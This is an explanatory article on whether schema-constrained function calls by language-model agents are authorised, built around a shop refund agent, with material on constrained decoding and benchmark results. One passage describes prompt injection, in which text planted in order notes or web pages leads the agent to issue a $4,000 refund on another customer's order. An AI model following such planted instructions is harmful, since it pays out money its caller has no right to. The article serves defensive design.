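# Authorisation of function calls made by language-model agents: what structured outputs do and do not guarantee

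## How a function call works and what permission to make it means

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model selects actions as well as generating text. The model can only produce output, so it cannot open a database or move money itself. Instead, a developer describes some functions to it, such as looking up an order or sending an email. The model can then output a *function call* (many vendors say "tool call"), which is a structured message that names one of those functions and supplies the values to run it with. Ordinary software reads the message and runs the function.

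That software needs a message it can read, and language models do not always produce one. Several vendors therefore offer *structured outputs*, which make a model's output match a schema that the developer supplies. A schema describes the fields and types an object may contain. *Strict mode* applies structured outputs to function calls. A call can be well formed without being permitted, and computer security had most of the vocabulary for discussing permission decades before language models.

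### The loop

For example, suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers and can call two functions. `get_order(order_id)` looks up an order, and `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` sends money back. Ana has logged in and owns order A-1001, for which she paid $40. She is the *caller*, the person or system on whose behalf a function runs. The shop's policy allows refunds only on the caller's own orders, up to the price paid. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists a similar use, issuing refunds for a lost order, among the samples in its guide to function calling.

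The *host application*, the shop's own software, sits between Ana and the model. Ana writes that her parcel never came and she wants a refund. The host sends the model her message along with a *tool definition* for each function, which contains a name, a description of when to use it and a schema for its arguments. Developers write the schema in JSON Schema, a language for describing data in JSON, a common text format. The schema for `issue_refund` might require an `order_id` that is a string and an `amount` that is a number, and allow no other fields. OpenAI's service places these definitions in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, so the model receives them as part of its input text.

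The model returns a call to `get_order` with the argument A-1001, but the function has not run yet. The host parses the call, looks up the order in the shop's database and sends the model a second request containing the conversation so far and the result. The model may then answer Ana, or it may return another call, this time to `issue_refund`, and the host repeats the process. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the same cycle as a loop that the application repeats as long as each response ends with a request to use a tool.

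"The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. It receives the function's schema and results, but not its code. For a few tools, including web search and code execution, the vendor's servers run the function and the shop's software takes no part. But `issue_refund` uses the shop's own payment system, so the host application runs it. The model's call is only text until the host does so, and the host can still refuse before then.

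It is easy to build a host that never checks whether a call is permitted. OpenAI's guide describes the function-calling cycle in five steps, and executing code comes directly after receiving a call. The guide tells developers, "You must execute it and return the result." Its sample program compares the function's name with the one it expects, parses the arguments and runs the function. That is enough for the sample function, which returns a horoscope. But if a developer put `issue_refund` into the same program, the agent would pay out whatever the arguments specified.

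### Four questions to ask of a call

Suppose that, after Ana's request, the model might produce any one of these outputs:

1. `Of course! I'm sending Ana her forty dollars back now.`
2. `{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1001", "amount": "forty"}}`
3. `{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "B-2002", "amount": 4000}}`

Order B-2002 belongs to another customer.

A person can understand the sentence, but a host that expects JSON cannot parse it, so no refund goes out. The call with "forty" parses but fails at the next step, because `amount` has to be a number and "forty" is a string. *Gecko* (2026), a simulation environment for improving agents' function calls, also separates these two steps. Its server parses a call, matches it to an operation, and only then applies the rules in that operation's schema: all required fields are present, there are no undefined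 fields, each value has the right type, and numbers and strings fall within any stated limits. Strict mode aims to prevent both kinds of failure during generation, by ruling out text that would break the format.

The $4,000 refund passes all of these checks, so it is a *valid call*. It is correct JSON, names a function that exists, and contains only the two required fields, each of the correct type. It would also pay out $4,000 on an order unrelated to Ana.

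A function call can parse and match its schema without being the right action for the task or being *authorised*. A call is authorised if policy permits this caller to make it with these arguments at this moment.

| Output, after Ana asks for her $40 back on A-1001 | Parses? | Matches the schema? | Right action? | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence promising a refund | No | – | – | – |
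| Refund "forty" on A-1001 | Yes | No | – | – |
| Refund 4000 on B-2002 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Refund 40 on A-1001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns of the table can differ, although they agree here. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives an example in which a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and the model may return a well-formed call for the weather in New York. That lookup is permitted, but it may be for the wrong city. Similarly, the shop's model might return a call to refund $40 on A-1001 when Ana only wanted to know where her parcel was. Policy permits that refund, but she didn't ask for it. In the opposite case, Ana types "B-2002" herself and demands a refund. If the model returns the refund call, it has done what she asked, but the shop still must not pay.

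*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws the line between these two questions differently. It separates a call's "syntactic validity" from its "semantic authorization", but authorisation there also depends on the task, the purpose and the destination of any data in the call. The paper is concerned with information that the model is allowed to see but not to pass on. For instance, an agent might need a customer's occupation to route a support request, while policy bars the agent from sending it to a marketing service. Under this broader definition, a call that serves the wrong purpose is unauthorised as well as unhelpful. The narrower definition is more practical in the refund case, because the host can decide from a login session and an order record without working out what Ana meant. But it misses the occupation case unless the shop's written policy mentions purposes.

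### Why a schema alone cannot settle authorisation

The IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, bars validation keywords from accepting or rejecting an input on any ground other than the schema and the input itself. In other words, validity depends on two things and authorisation on four:

valid(schema, call)

authorised(policy, caller, call, moment)

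Suppose the owner of B-2002 logs in and asks for a refund of the $4,000 she paid, and the host receives the third output again, character for character. The refund is now authorised, but the validator must return the same verdict as before because neither the schema nor the call has changed. Validation cannot distinguish the two cases, however carefully the developer wrote the schema. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) states that "Schema validation checks form, not authority." A call that was authorised once may also be unauthorised when repeated. Once Ana has her $40, a second identical call would take her refunds above the price she paid, but it would still match the schema.

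The host could partly solve this by writing a fresh schema for each caller, with A-1001 as the only value that `order_id` may take. OpenAI's guide suggests something simpler: if the application already knows which order the customer means, the developer should drop the `order_id` parameter and let code fill it in. The model then has no way to specify B-2002. The guide recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it can also serve as a security measure. In either version, however, the host has to look up Ana's orders before the model produces anything. The schema then records a decision that other code has made, and that code needs to know who Ana is and what she owns.

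### Identity, permission and borrowed authority

People often confuse authentication with authorisation. To *authenticate* someone is to verify who they are, and to *authorise* them is to grant them access to something. These definitions come from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, on which much later security writing draws. It gives the example of an airline where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The system can confirm that both are employees, but they have different powers.

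The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen senses of *authorization* in its glossary. The one closest to a function call is the process of verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. Ana's password proves only that she is Ana. The shop still has to find out whether she may have $4,000 on B-2002, and the same holds for the software that acts for her. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can hold a valid access token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

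Saltzer and Schroeder also listed eight design principles, three of which apply directly to the shop. *Least privilege* means giving every program and user only the powers the job requires, which limits the damage from an error or accident. *Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object for authority, and designers should be wary of reusing the result of an old check. *Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless specified conditions are met. For the refund agent, this means a payment credential with only the powers it needs, a decision on each refund rather than once at login, and no payment when the host cannot tell whose order it is.

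Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of protection, in their 1975 tutorial, excludes features that only prevent mistakes. Many systems at the time had such features, which could make an accidental breach unlikely, but Saltzer and Schroeder thought it wrong to claim that they provided any security. A format check closely resembles one of these features. For example, a rule that `amount` must be a number rejects "forty" but accepts 4000, whether or not that amount is authorised.

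Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than the definition suggests. The shop's agent serves every customer, so across all its conversations it needs permission to refund any order, but each conversation needs access to only one customer's orders. A narrower credential for each session would help, if the payment system can issue one. When an agent's work is more open-ended, it may be unclear in advance what permissions the job requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, and how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" a person. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*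 (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for November 2026.

The *confused deputy* problem can arise when a program acts on someone's behalf with powers of its own. The name comes from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code) in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

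Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence from the staff, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. The file name itself was valid. He considered having the compiler check for sensitive names but rejected the idea because the directory had other files to protect, the list of names would keep changing, and someone with proper access might have good reason to write there. He preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that both designate an object and carry the permission to use it. A user who held no capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to write to it.

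The refund agent has the same structure. The host holds a credential that works on every order, while Ana's authority covers only one order and $40. If the host runs the third output, it uses the shop's authority on Ana's behalf, and the payment service receives only a valid request from the shop. Surapani and colleagues argue that agents reintroduce the confused deputy problem because the party that chooses the action, the user who asked, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be different. In the shop, these are the model, Ana, the host and the payment service.

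The agent's case is worse than the compiler's in one respect, because a model composes its arguments from everything in its input, including order notes, emails and web pages that strangers wrote, whereas Tymshare's compiler used a name that a user had typed. The model may follow such text as an instruction even though its writer had no right to instruct it, which is called *prompt injection*. The $4,000 call can therefore appear even if Ana is honest. A host can catch the call by comparing its actual arguments with what policy allows the caller. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes this check as the one missing from agent frameworks.

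The refund on B-2002 raises specific questions to check against the evidence. How strong is the guarantee that a call will match its schema, and does the fixed format make calls more or less accurate than free text? If the host leaves `issue_refund` out of the list for some callers, can the model still call it? What do vendors claim about security? Will a model that has both functions and a plain statement of the refund policy keep to the policy unaided, and will it do so when its input contains a planted instruction to refund B-2002? If the host application has to make the decision, how many real applications do so, and how often do they get it right?

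## What constrained decoding guarantees and where the guarantee stops

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This procedure can pick a token that makes the JSON invalid. *Constrained decoding* removes such tokens before each pick. OpenAI and Anthropic both use it for strict mode, so strict mode can guarantee no more than constrained decoding does.

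### From a schema to the next token

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the technique as it first launched. When a request arrives with a new schema, OpenAI's servers convert it into a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules that defines which strings are legal. For `issue_refund`, the legal strings are the JSON objects that match the function's schema. In 2024 this conversion took under ten seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. The servers then stored the grammar, so later requests with the same schema had no such delay.

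The software recomputes the set of legal tokens after every token, because the set depends on the text so far. For example, an opening brace can start an object, but it is illegal after `{"val`, when the model is partway through the field name `value`.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of structured-output software, describes constrained decoding as a loop. On each pass, the software updates its position in the grammar and computes a *mask*, a list that marks every token in the vocabulary as allowed or excluded. It then runs the model to get each token's probability, sets the probabilities of excluded tokens to zero and samples from the rest. The loop stops when the sampled token is the one that marks the end of the output.

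A token is allowed if, after adding it, some continuation would still complete a legal string. Let p(v | prefix) be the probability that the model gives token v after the text so far, and let A be the set of allowed tokens. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, a mathematical treatment of the method, define the new probability q in a form equivalent to this:

q(v | prefix) = p(v | prefix) / (sum of p(w | prefix) over all w in A), if v is in A

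q(v | prefix) = 0, if v is not in A

Dividing by the sum *renormalises* the probabilities, meaning that it scales up the remaining ones until they add to 1.

For example, suppose a weather function has a `unit` field whose schema lists two values, celsius and fahrenheit. The model has written everything up to the opening quotation mark of that value. Treat each unit as a single token, and suppose that the model considers only three of them:

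| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| celsius | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 |
| kelvin | 0.3 | No | 0 |
| fahrenheit | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 |

The call will be valid whichever unit the software picks, but it will be wrong if the user asked for kelvin. Without the mask, the model would have written "kelvin" three times in ten, and each time the call would have failed validation, alerting the host application to the problem. With the mask, the application gets no such warning. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of structured outputs from small models, finds that constraints hurt when they "convert visible format failures into valid wrong decisions."

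OpenAI's current guide to the feature, *Structured outputs*, also warns that the model will always try to fit its answer to the schema, so it may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt what to return in that case, such as empty parameters. This works only if the schema allows such an answer, and the `unit` field above does not.

Tokens seldom line up with whole words, so the software also has to keep track of partly written words. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small formal language whose only operators are `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. Once the model has written "bv", the next token may be legal if it starts with "a", "l" or "o", but not if it starts with "x". The mask would likewise exclude "kelvin" at the letter k.

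Constrained decoding does not have to slow the model down. Geng and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on schemas for function calls. The median time per token was 15.4 milliseconds without constraints and about 30 milliseconds with the open-source engines Llamacpp and Outlines. It was 6.4 milliseconds with a third engine, Guidance, because Guidance can skip some of the decoding steps.

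### The guarantee, stated exactly

Alpay and Senturk prove that if masked decoding ends with the end-of-output token, the output is a string that the grammar allows. In their proof, every allowed token leaves text that can still be completed into a legal string, and the end-of-output token is allowed only when the text is already a complete legal string. After `{"order_id": "A-1001", "amount": 40`, for instance, the model cannot end its output because the object still lacks a closing brace.

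*Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem as a guarantee about the decoding procedure, which does not cover whether the output ends or means the right thing. In the refund call, the grammar for a plain JSON number allows another digit after every digit, so a model could keep writing valid zeros until it reached the limit on output length.

In the blog post *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, Willison (2024) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI on why strict mode was not the default. Sanders said that a confused model can get stuck printing technically valid output without ever closing the object, so the developer may wait a minute for the request to hit the limit and pay for all the useless tokens. He called such failures "rarer but more catastrophic" than ordinary ones, but still recommended strict mode in 99% of cases.

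The theorem also assumes that the software computes the mask correctly and that the grammar says the same thing as the developer's schema. The second assumption is the harder one to check. Geng and colleagues distinguish three levels of support for a schema:

- *Declared coverage*: the software accepts the schema without an error or a crash.
- *Empirical coverage*: the outputs seen in an experiment comply with the schema.
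- *True coverage*: the software permits every output that complies with the schema and no output that breaks it.

Only true coverage would give a developer the full guarantee, but no experiment can establish it because a schema may allow infinitely many outputs. Geng and colleagues therefore measured empirical coverage on a collection of nearly 10,000 real schemas, leaving out the easiest and hardest groups. They generated one output per schema and checked it with an ordinary validation library. They also calculated a *compliance rate*, empirical coverage divided by declared coverage.

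The closed systems in the comparison, from OpenAI and Google, had the lowest empirical coverage on all but one of the datasets, but their compliance rates were very high for the schemas they accepted. Geng and colleagues infer that these vendors chose to implement only the features they could support reliably. This helps developers whose schemas are accepted, but a single compliant output per schema is weak evidence that non-compliant ones were impossible. The model may have happened to follow a rule that the grammar failed to encode. The figures also date from early 2025, and vendors have been revising what they support.

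When a provider rejects a schema, the developer at least finds out. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, has a résumé schema that produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts when it was included in the prompt. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected the same schema when it was submitted through their structured-output features.

### Masking changes what the model would have chosen

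Masking checks only whether each token is legal so far, not how likely the model was to finish a legal string after choosing it. The output is therefore not guaranteed to be the model's best answer among the valid ones.

Suppose `issue_refund` had a third field, `reason`, that could be either "lost" or "damaged". The model writes one letter at a time and gives "defective" a probability of 0.6, "lost" 0.3 and "damaged" 0.1. If the software discarded every invalid output and tried again, the field would say "lost" 75% of the time, because "lost" has 0.3 of the 0.4 probability assigned to valid words. With masked decoding, the field says "damaged" 70% of the time, even though the model gave that word the lowest probability. The first letter is "d" with probability 0.7, because both "defective" and "damaged" begin with it. The mask allows "d" because "damaged" is valid, then blocks every letter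 that doesn't continue that word.

Özgü and colleagues give a purer case. Their grammar accepts 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. A model that chooses each digit by a fair coin toss makes all 17 equally likely, so each should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, however, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the remaining digits must then be 0, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

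They also built a small correction model that estimates how likely each candidate token is to lead to a legal string and adjusts the probabilities accordingly. Averaged across their grammars, the full versions of the correction came roughly four to five times closer than plain masking to the distribution the model should have had, with no more than 1.25 times the running time. The format guarantee still holds because the correction only reweights tokens that the mask already allows. But they tested it on database queries and a language for bit operations, so its effect on function calls is an open question.

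For a refund agent, a valid value in a constrained field is weak evidence of what the model would have written without the constraint. "Damaged" may mean that the model judged the parcel damaged, or it may be the permitted value closest to a different answer. A host that used `reason` to decide whether to pay would be relying on a value partly determined by the mask.

### Facts that a fixed grammar leaves out

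A schema can require a string without limiting it to strings that refer to something. Zhang and colleagues call a name that fits the grammar but does not exist in the current environment a *ghost reference*. In one of their tests, a small model wrote database queries under a grammar that accepted any identifier as a column name. All 90 queries in a subset they had selected for difficulty were valid SQL but would have failed because they named a column that was not in the database.

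The remedy rebuilds part of the grammar while the model is writing, using the names that exist at that moment. When the model reaches a column name, the mask allows only the columns in the database. This makes ghost references impossible, but throughput is 10.6% to 17.8% lower than with XGrammar, a standard constrained-decoding engine.

The shop could use the same method to stop its agent from inventing order numbers. If `order_id` is declared as a string, the model can generate a refund call for Z-9999, an order that doesn't exist. A grammar built from the shop's order database would exclude Z-9999, but it would still allow B-2002, a real order that isn't Ana's, unless the host first limited the list to her orders.

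### Four ways of asking for a structured answer

Developers can get JSON from a model in at least four ways, which offer different guarantees.

The simplest way to get structured output is to ask for JSON in the prompt. Nothing then restricts the model's output, so the result depends on how well the model follows instructions. *ExtractBench* reports that trailing commas and truncated JSON accounted for 39% of the errors with prompting alone.

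*JSON mode* is an OpenAI setting that makes the output parse as JSON but doesn't enforce a schema. The developer must still ask for JSON in the conversation. Otherwise the model may produce spaces, which JSON permits, until it reaches the token limit. To help prevent this, OpenAI's service returns an error if the word "JSON" doesn't appear in the input. For the shop, JSON mode would rule out the sentence promising Ana her money, but not the refund of "forty".

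In *best-effort function calling*, the model receives the function's schema and has been trained to follow such schemas, but no mask enforces the field types. OpenAI says JSON mode is always on during function calling, so the arguments should parse, but they may still have the wrong type. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking function that needs a whole number of passengers and gets `"two"` or `"2"` instead. Training makes such errors less common. At the 2024 launch, OpenAI reported that its newest model complied with complex schemas on the company's own benchmark 93% of the time with training alone and 100% with constrained decoding added.

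Strict mode applies the mask to the arguments of a function call. Anthropic guarantees that the arguments follow the function's schema and that the function's name comes from either the tools provided in the request or Anthropic's own server tools.

| Method | Does the output parse as JSON? | Does it match the schema? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | Often | Often |
| JSON mode | Yes, with exceptions | No guarantee |
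| Best-effort function calling at OpenAI | Yes, with exceptions | Often |
| Strict mode | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |

### When strict mode is not on

The most avoidable mistake is assuming strict mode is on when it is off. OpenAI's two request interfaces, Chat Completions and the newer Responses, treat a missing `strict` setting differently. According to OpenAI's guide to function calling, Chat Completions uses best-effort calling unless the developer asks for strict mode. Responses instead tries to convert the schema into a form that strict mode accepts, and if that fails, it falls back to best-effort calling and still answers the request.

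The only sign of this fallback is `strict: false` in the response. A developer who doesn't check for it could wrongly assume for months that the refund agent's calls are guaranteed to match the schema. Setting `strict: true` is safer, because OpenAI then rejects a schema that does not meet the requirements and explains what is missing. The schema must forbid extra fields in every object and make every field required, although a developer can let an optional field be null. The guide recommends always enabling strict mode, but its Python sample for the Responses interface omits the setting and relies on the automatic conversion. The fallback matters more now that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, accepts function calls only through Responses.

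OpenAI documents another case for *fine-tuned* models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples. If such a model makes several calls in one turn, strict mode switches off for those calls, so two refunds issued together by a shop's fine-tuned model would have no schema guarantee. At launch in 2024, OpenAI warned that parallel calls from any model might not match their schemas. Developers can avoid the problem by setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false, which limits the model to one call per turn.

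Anthropic's documentation describes no automatic fallback of this kind, but *Structured outputs* sets a maximum of 20 strict tools per request. Together, the strict schemas in a request can have at most 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type. These limits keep the conversion of schemas to grammars from taking too long, since each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar. The service also stops any conversion that takes more than 180 seconds.

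An agent with 30 functions therefore has to leave at least ten of them non-strict or divide them among several requests. Anthropic advises reserving strict mode for functions where a schema violation would cause real problems. `issue_refund` would be an obvious choice for strict mode, and `get_order` could probably do without it. Anthropic's ready-made toolsets for operating a computer or a browser do not accept the strict setting.

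### When strict mode is on and the output still breaks the schema

Both vendors warn that when a model refuses a request on safety grounds, its message may not follow the schema. OpenAI puts such messages in a separate `refusal` field. Anthropic marks them with the stop reason `refusal` but still returns HTTP status 200, the code for success. A host that checks only the status code would therefore try to parse the refusal as if it followed the schema.

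Output can also reach the token limit before the object is complete, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Anthropic reports the stop reason `max_tokens` and recommends retrying with a higher limit. OpenAI marks the response as incomplete, and does the same when its content filter interrupts the output. The host should discard a truncated call. Some programs try to repair broken JSON by adding the missing brace, but if the limit cut off `"amount": 400` after the second digit, the repaired call would match the schema and refund $40 instead of $400.

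Anthropic makes an exception for capital letters. When a schema lists the permitted values of a field, the model may return one of them with different capitalisation, such as "Conversation Topic 3" instead of "Conversation topic 3" in Anthropic's example. Unlike a refusal or truncation, this gives software no signal to check, because the response completes normally with no error or special stop reason. The exception also applies to strict function calls. Anthropic tells developers to ignore case when comparing such values and to avoid lists in which two values differ only in case. A shop with case-sensitive order numbers would have to be careful about ignoring case, since two different orders could then look the same.

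### Whether a schema can cap a refund

In JSON Schema, `minimum` and `maximum` set the lowest and highest values allowed for a number, and `multipleOf` requires a multiple of a given number. Whether strict mode enforces these keywords depends on the vendor, so a developer who writes `"maximum": 500` in the definition of `issue_refund` can't assume that strict mode will rule out a $4,000 refund.

OpenAI's current guide lists `minimum`, `maximum` and `multipleOf` as supported, along with versions of the two limits that exclude the boundary value. Its example is a temperature field that must lie between −130 and 130. OpenAI supports none of the three keywords for fine-tuned models. The support appears to be fairly new, at least across OpenAI's models as a whole. An older version of Microsoft's *Structured outputs*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, lists all three as unsupported.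 Advice based on that list may now be out of date.

Anthropic supports none of the three on any model. This is a product choice, because constrained decoding can enforce a ceiling with a grammar that spells out the allowed digits. For whole dollar amounts from 0 to 40, the grammar would allow any single digit, or a 1, 2 or 3 followed by any digit, or 40. After a 4, the mask would allow only a 0 or the end of the number. The documentation of dottxt, another supplier of structured-output software, lists `minimum` and `maximum` as supported for all numbers and `multipleOf` for integers.

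| Service | `minimum` and `maximum` | `multipleOf` |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard models | Supported | Supported |
| OpenAI, fine-tuned models | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Anthropic | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| dottxt | Supported | Supported for integers |

If the shop used Claude and sent a schema with `"maximum": 500` directly to Anthropic's service, it would get an error. But many developers use Anthropic's *SDK*, a library of helper code that prepares requests, and most of its helpers move the unsupported limit from the schema to the field's description. The model then receives the limit as text, which may influence the amount it writes, but the grammar still allows any number, including a refund of $4,000 or −$40.

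The limit then has to be checked after generation. Anthropic says that the SDK compares the response with the developer's original schema, including the limits the SDK removed, "if the helper validates responses." The `parse()` helper validates them. Another helper, `transform_schema()`, only returns the simplified schema, so a developer who uses it has to write the check. Anthropic's examples of strict function calls use neither helper and only print what the model returned. If a developer copied one of them for `issue_refund`, the arguments would have the correct types, but nothing would enforce the maximum refund.

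A developer can still put a ceiling into the grammar. Anthropic's flight-search example lists the whole numbers from 1 to 10 as the only permitted values for `passengers`. Such a list is practical for passengers, but a list of every amount up to $500 in cents would have 50,000 entries. Anthropic also supports simple text patterns, so a developer could declare `amount` as a string of one to three digits, which would cap it at 999. The host would have to convert the string to a number before paying.

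Even a maximum that the grammar enforces would suit the refund policy poorly, because the right limit differs from order to order. A maximum of $500 would block a legitimate $4,000 refund to the owner of B-2002, but raising it to $4,000 would let Ana receive $400 on an order that cost her $40.

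## Benchmarks of structured calls against free text

Researchers have measured how often function calls parse, match the schema, and name the right function with the right arguments. People often quote a result for one of these measures as though it covered the others. Fixed formats help calls parse and match the schema, especially when the schema is complicated or the model is weak. Researchers disagree about whether fixed formats make models better or worse at choosing the right call, partly because the studies compare different things.

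### Parsing and matching the schema

The best-known figures come from the August 2024 launch of structured outputs. On OpenAI's own tests of complex schemas, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 scored 100% with structured outputs, while the older gpt-4-0613 scored under 40%. The change of model accounts for at least 53 points of that gap, because the newer model scored 93% without constrained decoding. Constrained decoding added the remaining 7 points.

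The split would look different if the old model were the starting point. OpenAI also offered strict mode for function calls on gpt-4-0613, but the announcement doesn't give the model's score in that mode. If it was 100%, the mask would account for the whole gap.

Geng and colleagues measured compliance on their collection of real schemas. They gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model each schema and two worked examples, and let it write either freely or under an open-source engine such as Guidance. OpenAI's service used OpenAI's own model, so its figures are not directly comparable with Llama's. The table shows how often the output complied:

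| Schemas | Llama alone | Llama with Guidance | OpenAI, all schemas | OpenAI, accepted schemas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 29% | 97% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 12% | 92% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 9% | 100% |

The function-call schemas were the easiest, and even this very small model matched nine in ten of them unaided. `issue_refund` is a very simple schema with two required fields, so the shop might see little difference with strict mode on. The mask matters much more for large schemas. OpenAI's figures for all schemas are low because the service rejected most of the GitHub ones. Even among the schemas it accepted, compliance was sometimes below the 100% that OpenAI reported on its own tests.

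Geng and colleagues also ran the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, in which each case pairs a schema with some valid and some invalid objects. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid object in 38 of the 45 categories, while Guidance did so in only one. But Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. An engine that accepts almost every schema may not enforce every part of them, so a host should validate the arguments again before running the call. Guidance's good results should be read with some caution because the benchmark comes from the Guidance project's own code repository.

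Even parse rates can vary enormously with the task. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked several small models to answer questions in JSON without a mask. Claude 3 Haiku's output failed to parse on 60% of maths word problems but on only 0.09% of medical diagnoses. GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate was at most 0.13% on all six tasks. These models are long out of date, but the spread is a reason for developers to measure failures on their own agent's tasks.

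### Naming the right function with the right arguments

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is a standard test of whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, an ability the paper describes as essential for agents. A typical single-turn item contains a user's request, the available functions and the correct calls. It doesn't record who the user is or what they are authorised to do. If an item's request were "refund $4,000 on B-2002", a model would score a point for making that call whether or not the user was authorised to request it.

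The current version, BFCL v4, has 5,106 samples, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, the documentation of a testing tool. The benchmark can test a model through its native function-calling feature or through an ordinary prompt that lists the functions and asks for calls as text. Testing a model both ways would allow a direct comparison, but the headline scores don't provide one. LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a third-party tracker, lists 56 model variants with scores from 7.2 to 77.5. Agentic tasks such as web search and memory make up 40% of the score and multi-turn conversations another 30%, so a low score may have little to do with the call format. The tracker also doesn't record the testing setup behind its top score.

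In the GitHub discussion *Why Does Function Calling Lower Model Accuracy on Berkeley Leaderboard?*, a user quotes leaderboard scores for GPT-4-1106-Preview of 85.65 with a prompt and 79.65 with native calling. The six-point loss is interesting because both scores are for the same model on the same leaderboard. But this is a user's report about an old model and an earlier state of the benchmark, so current models may not show the same loss.

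*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared native JSON calls with Python scripts that call the same functions. It tested 14 models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 items from BFCL v4. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every required call with the right arguments.

| Model | JSON calls | Python script |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
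| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Mean of all 14 models | 78.6% | 77.0% |

The best model got 86.4% of the items right with JSON calls, and many of the errors would have passed a schema check.

Patel and colleagues emphasise that scripts matched or beat JSON calls for 11 of the 14 models. However, each score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly four or five points either way, and only two of the gains, for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, are large enough that the intervals do not overlap. Three older models scored much lower with scripts because they wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed an actual line break, so Python rejected the script. The results count these parsing failures as wrong calls.

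The study compares JSON with Python, which has a strict syntax of its own, so it doesn't test structure against free text. It does show that JSON is not always the best structure for a model that writes good code. For some models, scripts helped most on chains of 2 to 20 dependent calls, where Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 96.2% to 90.4%, and these results come from only 52 items. The test functions also just returned their own arguments, so the model had to work out each intermediate result itself, such as the circumference of a circle. A refund agent couldn't do this, since it has to look up what Ana paid before it knows how much to refund.

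Native calls could be incomplete when a task needed many of them at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in tasks with up to 70, but did so in only 75% of trials at 72 calls and in none at 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100. A shop that asked its agent to refund every customer of a cancelled event might therefore get a batch of valid calls with some customers missing. Schema validation wouldn't reveal the omission, because it checks only the calls that were made.

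Small differences on these benchmarks also depend on the quality of the scoring. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) audited BFCL and three other benchmarks by rerunning their evaluations and having people judge whether flagged attempts had achieved what the user wanted. Patel and colleagues cite the audit, which found 20% disagreement between people and BFCL's scoring when a language model does the grading. They avoided that problem by using ordinary code to compare calls with the answer key, but acknowledge that the key may contain errors.

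### What a schema leaves unsaid

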